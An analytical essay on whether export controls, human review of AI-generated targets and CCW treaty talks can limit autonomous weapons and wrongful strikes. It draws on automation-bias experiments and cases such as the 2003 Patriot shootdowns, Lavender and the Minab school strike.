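The Missile Technology Control Regime, established in 1987, is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states. Its members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. They have more discretion over drones with the same range but a smaller payload. The regime exists to limit the delivery of weapons of mass destruction, so its criteria do not include whether a person or software selects the target. An American MQ-9 Reaper exceeds both thresholds even though its crew watch a video feed and choose what to hit, while a quadcopter that finds a tank by itself and carries a two-kilogram charge falls far below them.

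The United States has also relaxed the presumption for large drones. Since 2020 it has reviewed those slower than 800 kilometres an hour case by case, according to the *UAV Policy Update* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-licensing office. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone sales much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

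The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree on lists of these goods by consensus, but each decides which exports to license. The arms list includes target recognition and tracking equipment specially designed for military use, which is about as close as any of these regimes comes to controlling autonomy. A shop-bought camera and minicomputer do not meet that description, even if the buyer later adds software that detects tanks.

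Wassenaar's long-standing controls on civilian drones cover those that can fly out of their operator's sight for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also cope with strong gusts. A US rule of August 2026 dropped the wind test and raised the endurance threshold for national-security controls from 30 minutes to three hours, while tightening controls on exports to countries under sanctions or embargoes, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). China's new rules, in force since 18 November, also use a three-hour threshold, according to Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026). Most battery-powered quadcopters cannot fly for even an hour. An armed drone needs an arms licence regardless of endurance, but an army can buy unarmed drones and add warheads itself.

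### The chip rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It rates them by "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip for training and running large models, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800.

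| Chip or threshold | Total processing performance |
|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX minicomputer | At most about 800 |
| Lowest score at which a chip may need a licence for China | 1,600 |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review of sales to China | 21,000 |
| Computing power that a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies before the licence rule applies | 12 million |

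Until January 2026, US officials presumed they would refuse licences to export H200 chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips, and the volume shipped to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers. The exporter must also certify that the sale does not breach the rules on military users and that the customer will screen remote users.

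Washington then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but few chips arrived. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. She did not explain why. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At the end of 2026, China's government may therefore be limiting legal sales of the H200 more than the US government is.

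The US tightened a different part of the rules on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H200s) to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the bureau also removed an export-control category for AI model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model.

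Other American rules depend on the buyer. Exporters need licences to send many goods to military users in China, or to companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the government considers a security risk. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended such controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the extension that November. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, a listed arms manufacturer may find it easier to buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

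### From fewer chips to fewer weapons

Officials justify the November rule partly by its effect on weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that a rival with enough computing power could train models that help it develop "advanced conventional weapons", among other things. Chip controls limit autonomous weapons only if they leave the rival with less computing power, the shortage weakens its models, the weaker models hold back its weapons software, and its army responds by fielding fewer autonomous weapons or fielding them later.

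The controls seem to reduce China's computing power, but many restricted chips still get through. The chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a news aggregator's summary (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is about a million chips. Prosecutors catch some of this trade. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* describes an investigation, unsealed in December 2025, that involved $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of a much larger sum, $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says that some of those chips may have gone to China. However, SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion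 of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Some of that business may only move elsewhere, but customers would be unlikely to delay or cancel so much if the rule were easy to ignore.

Less computing power probably weakens a country's large models, but the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed ones. Without export controls, the gap might be smaller, or Chinese developers might be ahead. Nobody can measure the controls' effect directly, and developers short of chips have a strong reason to find ways to train with less computing power. Even if the controls account for the whole gap, three months is very little time in a weapons programme.

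The argument is weakest when it is extended from large models to weapons software. Suppose an engineer trains a vision model on 800,000 labelled images, as many as the maker of South Korea's Cheongeom missile used, and goes through the set 100 times. If a data-centre chip can process 300 images a second, the training takes about three days on one chip. A company could do it with a tiny fraction of the computing that the new rule does not restrict, which is equivalent to 760 chips. Collecting and labelling the images would probably be harder than obtaining the chip, although an army at war has plenty of footage.

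Some military software needs far more computing power than the software on a drone. Engineers may run millions of simulated battles to train a swarm to divide up targets, and a large language model that helps plan strikes runs on data-centre chips. Chip controls could slow both, so they would affect decision-support systems more than the drone that makes the final choice, much as withdrawing Claude would.

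An army with weaker models will not necessarily field fewer autonomous weapons. Jamming makes armies want these weapons even when chips are scarce, and Russia appears to have used them despite lagging in frontier AI.

### What the Chinese military buys

Public records suggest that the Chinese military buys AI chips in small batches. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined eight months of the military's purchasing records from 2020. It could identify 97 individual AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Because the purchases predate Washington's broad controls on such chips, the study shows how much the military relied on American designs but doesn't measure how well it evades the controls.

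Later tenders do show evasion of the controls. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had kept buying restricted Nvidia chips through little-known suppliers. An army unit in Wuxi had sought four chips, and the Harbin Institute of Technology, already on the US Entity List, had bought six to train a deep-learning model.

Published tenders leave out secret purchases, which may be much larger. But even a handful of chips, though useless for building a frontier model, is enough to train software that recognises tanks. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right about the scale of smuggling, inspectors trying to stop a six-chip purchase would have to find those chips among about a million.

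China's military may also care less about American chips than it used to. In 2025 Reuters reported that the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analyzed several hundred tenders and found more contractors promising to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's chips. A contractor may promise this to please the buyer and still use Nvidia servers.

### Western parts in Russian weapons

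Sanctions on Russia are much broader than the chip controls on China. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan forbid the export of most electronics that Russia could use in weapons, and they share a list of 50 high-priority categories, with integrated circuits at the top. Of all export controls, these should have the best chance of keeping cheap modules out of drones.

Export controls haven't limited autonomy in weapons. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), a study of debris collected since 2022, found that Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons have relied heavily on foreign commercial parts. Ukrainian intelligence found that the control system of each Geran drone, a Russian version of the Iranian Shahed, uses eight to 12 German-made transistors, the German broadcaster DW reported. Russia aimed to build 40,000 Geran-2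 drones a year, which would require 320,000 to 480,000 of these transistors.

Jetson computers, unlike transistors, can make a drone autonomous. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* reports that the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence believes can find and select targets by itself, uses a $249 Jetson Orin module as its central processor. The module sits inside a small computer made in China. In August 2026 Ukraine announced that it had found another Jetson in a new Russian cruise missile. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes that this version came out in 2023, a year after Nvidia left Russia. It therefore cannot have come from old Russian stock.

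Nvidia replied that used Jetsons are available from many resellers. It had told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor it caught breaking export controls (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). That policy is reasonable for new modules, but it is hard to see how Nvidia could trace a used one that a student sold online and a trader then carried abroad in a suitcase.

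The evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian intelligence, which wants stricter sanctions. The modules exist, and the agency publishes photographs of them, but the same computer can handle navigation or follow a target that a person picked, so its presence does not show that a weapon selects its own targets.

The recovered weapons also can't show how many more Russia would have built without sanctions. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026). If so, better enforcement of sanctions could still limit Russia's weapons production.

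### DJI's halt to sales

On 26 April 2022 DJI, the Chinese firm that dominates the civilian drone market, suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine, saying it wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat. This was a supplier's restriction on whole drones rather than an export control, but it faced the same problem of resale.

The halt in sales did not keep DJI's drones out of the war, because both armies kept buying them from shops and traders in other countries. The New York Times, using Russian customs data, counted more than $12 million in Chinese drones and parts sold to Russia in the year after the invasion, including DJI products. In 2023 Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, claimed that his country was buying 60% of the Mavic drones DJI produced, though this may have been an exaggeration.

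The episode suggests that a seller cannot keep a small mass-market product from a determined army by closing its own shops, though it isn't direct evidence about autonomy, because a person flies a Mavic. A government can do more, because it can require every exporter to get a licence and can inspect shipments. Since 18 November 2026 China has required export licences for autopilots specially designed for drones, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). If officials refuse licences for military buyers, this rule could affect autonomous weapons more directly than American limits on data-centre chips, because Chinese factories make so many of the world's small drones and parts. The commerce ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its requirements.

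### The exporter's own weapons

Even if American export controls slow China's work on autonomous weapons, the United States can still build as many as it likes, and the people those weapons target are no safer. Looser American rules on drone exports may increase the total number of autonomous weapons. The United States wants to win drone sales away from Turkish and Chinese manufacturers, and foreign orders help pay for factories that also supply American forces.

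Supporters of the controls can answer that if a rival falls behind, the Pentagon has one less reason to hurry. This is plausible, but there is little sign of it so far. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command four years after the chip controls began.

China's controls, by contrast, might slow American drone production. *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Beijing began strictly reviewing each export of controlled drones, key components and related technology to the United States. A week later, Washington announced tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones to encourage production at home, which would make the United States less vulnerable to such controls.

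### Worse weapons and home-grown chips

A rival that cannot get good chips may use bad ones. If Russia ran out of Jetsons, its engineers could fit a weaker computer and shrink the vision model until it ran fast enough. A smaller model will usually make more mistakes. Controls would then reduce wrongful autonomous strikes only if

(attacks with controls) × (error rate with controls) < (attacks without controls) × (error rate without controls)

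If export controls left an army with a weaker computer for its autonomous weapons, and their error rate rose from 2% to 3%, the number of autonomous attacks would have to fall by more than a third before the controls reduced the number of mistaken attacks. If the computer were too slow to recognise targets, the army would have to use pilots, and the result would depend on how often the pilots erred. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which of these would happen.

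The rival may also build its own chip industry. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia, because Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the home market. Most of each Chinese company's licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Once Chinese factories can meet their own army's needs, the army will not need chips that require a US licence.

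It is less clear that the controls caused this. China had been spending heavily on semiconductors for years before 2022, and Beijing kept restricting H200 imports after Washington agreed to allow them. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway, and reversing them now might not stop it.

### Delay and higher cost

Defenders of export controls reply that smuggling and substitutes don't prove the controls have failed, because nobody expected a perfect blockade. They want to make the rival pay more and wait longer. This is a good argument for controlling data-centre chips. A company that needs tens of thousands of these chips has to find money, electricity and a building, which makes it easier to notice, and even a few months' delay matters in a field that moves so quickly.

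The same defence works poorly for the module on a drone. If Russia put a $249 Jetson in each of the 40,000 Geran-2s it aimed to build in a year, the modules would cost about $10 million at the list price. If smugglers tripled the price, Russia would pay another $20 million, or about $500 per drone, which would add 1.4% to the cost of a $35,000 drone. A shortage would hurt Russia more than the higher price, but 40,000 modules, each smaller than a bank card, would fit on a few pallets.

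## Whether human approval prevents wrongful strikes

An army that replaces a supplier or smuggles in a $249 module can still promise that a person will approve every target. The Pentagon makes this promise about Maven, and Amodei objects to weapons that remove people from the decision entirely. Human approval reduces wrongful deaths only if the person notices when the software is wrong and stops the strike.

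### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 people as enemy fighters and is wrong about 100 of them. An officer who catches 30% of the errors still approves 70 wrongful strikes, while one who catches 90% approves 10. In both cases a person has approved every strike, so the army could truthfully say that no machine had decided to kill anyone.

Even the less careful officer prevents 30 wrongful strikes, provided the list would have been as long without her. But commanders may accept a longer list because they know someone will check it. If the list grows to 1,429 nominations with the same error rate, she approves 100 wrongful strikes, as many as the shorter list would have caused without review.

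An officer who distrusts targeting software can remove some of its errors without being able to recognise them. If the software nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and she rejects 30% at random, she removes about 30 errors along with 270 correct targets. About one in ten of the people she approves is still a mistake.

### The aircraft test

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an AI decision aid more than its reliability justifies. In the opposite error, algorithm aversion, people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that they should follow it. Either error can kill people. The crew of the USS Vincennes, for instance, disregarded a correct altitude reading before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

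Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer.

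The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The experimenters described it either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and its advice was either right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and participants got no advice in a ninth.

Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time after AI advice, people with a moderate amount 25%, and people with the most 16%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Participants with perfect practice scores switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

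Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because some of the advice was right. The average participant had identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to accept help. The experiment is better evidence of who is easily swayed than of how many wrong targets a trained officer would approve.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials in those rounds, including trials in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, when the AI was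 wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

If officers caught errors in a target list as well as the cadets did, they would approve only about eight of the 100 wrong nominations. But the cadets answered before they saw the machine's answer, whereas an officer reviewing nominations sees the machine's answer first. The cadets also rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, about as often as the public did, so they were less likely than the public to accept wrong advice but no better at recognising correct advice.

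The cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested, even though the description had no connection to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it suggests that an army could mislead its best-trained officers by overstating how well it has tested a system.

### When people cannot check the advice

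People defer to a machine much more often when they cannot check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

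In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people reversed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, which had 423, they reversed it 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its answers were random.

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap between Holbrook's participants and the cadets. The cadets could look at the wing again, while the participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol. Participants who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start. They were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real targeting.

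*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real decision-support system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that they found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

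This study is the best evidence against the common assumption that officers approve whatever a machine recommends. But it concerns their willingness to approve strikes, not their ability to spot a wrong one. More detailed information removed the difference between software and human sources, which is an improvement only if the software deserves as much trust as the analysts. *AI for Military Support*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), drew attention to the study, and one of his readers wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they knew they were being observed.

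People may ignore AI advice, in which case it neither misleads nor helps them. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets clips of a person producing either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had a correct AI label, some an incorrect one and some none. The labels made no significant difference to whether the cadets shot the right people, although with so few participants the researchers could have missed a small effect. In the clear clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a man in uniform held a rifle but only 32% when he held an oddly shaped camera.

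### What helps a reviewer catch errors

A reviewer who looks longer usually catches more errors, although each extra minute adds less than the one before. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper about checking AI's work, mentions a simple curve with this shape. It can be adapted to targeting as follows:

catch rate = c × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the time the reviewer spends on each target, τ is a constant that is smaller for a reviewer who finds errors faster, and c is the share of errors detectable from the file. If all errors are detectable and a reviewer catches 30% of them in 20 seconds, then τ is about 56 seconds, and catching 90% takes about 129 seconds. The table applies these invented figures to the 1,000 nominations.

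| Time per target | Total time | Wrongful approvals if the file could reveal every error | Wrongful approvals if it could reveal half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 70 | 85 |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 34 | 67 |
| 129 seconds | 36 hours | 10 | 55 |

If half of the errors leave no trace in the file, the reviewer approves at least 50 wrong targets however long she looks. To catch these errors, she needs independent information, such as a recent photograph or the opinion of an analyst who has not seen the machine's recommendation. Talbert (2026) points out in *The Triage Trap* that the software may also determine which options reach a commander. A commander who rejects the building on the screen would then still be unable to consider one that the software left out.

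A heavy workload reduces the time for reviewing each target. One officer with 1,000 nominations and an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each. At Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day, a 129-second review of each would take 179 hours, or 23 officers working eight hours each. An army could easily assign that many, although a decision to kill someone deserves far more than two minutes. Tiredness can also affect an officer's judgment. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* reports that tired participants in an experiment on detecting undersea threats were more confident in their false alarms.

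Better software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. In the *Counting the Bandages* model, people spend less time checking when they believe errors are rarer. If engineers cut wrong nominations from 100 to ten, but the reviewer relaxed and her catch rate fell from 90% to 30%, she would approve seven wrongful strikes instead of ten. A 90% cut in wrong nominations would then reduce wrongful strikes by only 30%.

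The reviewer must also be free to refuse. An officer might recognise 90 of the 100 errors but have to justify each rejection to an impatient superior, while approval takes one click. If she insists on only a third of her objections, she stops 30 wrongful strikes, no more than the officer who noticed only 30 errors. The Canadian think tank CIGI warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that deliberation shrinks when commanders measure success by the speed and scale of targeting.

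### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in its summary of the Tornado inquiry that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to recognise generic threats, but not false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had limited information about what else was in the sky.

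A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot batteries had worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the main fighting and nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi missiles, so an object on the radar was far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than an enemy missile. The procedures, however, were suited to a heavy missile attack. Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid.

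The Tornado's crew died even though people were operating the battery. The operators had little time or independent information, and their training discouraged them from doubting the computer. The case supports the worry about automation bias, but operators with a working data link might have made a different decision using the same software.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military system that helps analysts identify suspected militants. The best-known account of it is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. They also said that the army had checked a sample and found Lavender wrong about 10% of the time, and that some reviewers then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly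 to confirm that it was a man.

If the 10% error rate applied to everyone on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds per person, one officer would need about 206 hours to review the whole list. Checking that the target was male could reveal that the system had confused a militant with his wife, but not with his brother or a neighbour who now had his old phone.

None of these figures is official, and the Israeli military did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and maintained that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE credits the military with procedural safeguards and a culture of using such tools critically.

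Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They believe the way the army used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, commanders are more to blame and reviewers less, but there weren't necessarily fewer wrongful strikes. A commander who knowingly accepts a 10% error rate isn't showing automation bias, but a reviewer who faithfully applies that policy will still approve many of the same wrong targets.

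### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to the Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to 175, including at least 123 children.

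The Pentagon had published no findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026). Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had reached its final stages by June. Lawmakers demanded the results in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Hegseth's advisers then told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until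 After the Midterms* (2026).

Public knowledge of the causes comes from officials who spoke to the press. In September Bloomberg reported that, according to officials involved in the internal review, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The newsletter writer Erfan (2026) relayed this story in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline overstates the findings, since AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed any of them. The Iranian state broadcaster, in PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), emphasised the officials' admission that they had known within hours that the US military was responsible.

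The role of the software is less clear. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the war, and commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. No public evidence shows whether Maven, or the Claude model it reportedly still used, nominated the school as a target, ranked it or summarised intelligence about it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). Amodei said a human makes the final decision. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) disputes the claim that officers in this war approved strikes in seconds.

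Even a slow and careful officer might have approved this strike if the only image in the file was out of date. If the officials' account is right, the reviewers lacked independent information, and the staff who might have supplied it had lost their jobs. By the Pentagon's account of how it uses Maven, the strike was also not an autonomous decision, so neither Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare nor a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would have prevented it.

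### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it. She drew on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems they struggled to understand.

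An officer who approves software-generated targets may be blamed for mistakes that other people helped cause. The Cove, the Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". If the strike kills the wrong person, the commander's name is on the approval. The engineer who trained the model, the general who set the error threshold and the official who cut the analysts' jobs are much less directly connected to the strike.

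Blame does not always fall on the operator. American investigators found no violation of law in the Kabul strike, and officials who spoke to Bloomberg about Minab reportedly pointed to imagery, staffing and software. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care. An officer may approve a target quickly because she expects the system to be blamed for any mistake, and then be blamed herself.

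The idea also gives a reason to distrust the assurance that a human makes the final decision. Anthropic and the Pentagon have both relied on this assurance. It can be true even if the human had no realistic chance of noticing an error, and it directs attention away from the people who designed the process.

### Better conditions for the reviewer

Defenders of human approval reply that these failures are a reason to improve the conditions reviewers work under, not to remove reviewers. Without a reviewer, all 100 wrongful strikes in the example would go ahead. Removing people would not have given the Patriot crews the better training and data link they needed, or the officers targeting Minab the newer photograph they apparently needed.

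Some evidence suggests that training and better procedures can reduce overtrust in AI. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training, which includes making decisions with AI, may explain why cadets followed bad advice less often, though they cannot prove it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people take time to think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such rules reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but nobody has shown that they would work as well in a command post.

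An army could test its reviewers by planting known errors among the target nominations, with safeguards to prevent anyone from attacking the planted targets, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The army could also count how many correct nominations the reviewers reject, to make sure they were not just rejecting more of everything. There is no such public catch rate for Maven or Lavender, so outsiders cannot tell whether their reviewers resemble the officer who approves ten wrongful strikes or the one who approves 70.

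Even good review can fail to reduce deaths if the list of targets grows fast enough. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. Suppose instead that one in ten of the targets is wrong in both cases. The analysts would make ten mistakes a year without any review. The AI system would make about 1,825, and a reviewer who caught 90% of them would still approve more than 180.

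Shereshevsky worries that even lawful strikes become far more numerous when an army no longer runs out of targets. With Yuval Shany, he has proposed allowing strikes based on targeting software only against high-value targets, or presuming a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by hiding among civilians. Limiting targets would also give reviewers fewer nominations to check and more time for each.

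## Whether states will agree to limits and keep them

An army that gives its reviewers fewer targets and more time may strike less often than an enemy that doesn't, so commanders have reason to want any limit to bind both sides. States have sought a shared limit on autonomous weapons since 2013, mostly in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single objection can stop a decision.

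### From the 2013 mandate to the Seventh Review Conference

In November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following May. After three such meetings they set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group produced 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the one in 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

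In 2023 the parties tried a more careful formula, asking the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted guidelines work on the same document. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to negotiate from, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view.

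The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in Geo News, said the report defines these weapons and is a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But the report is not binding, and it leaves open whether a treaty will follow.

### What states agreed in November 2026

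States had two timetables to choose from at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. A protocol is a binding treaty attached to the CCW. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

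Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia had already blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then shrank, although a clear majority had backed Schialer's proposal. By Friday afternoon the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and that night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still contained an instruction for states to "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions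 was gone.

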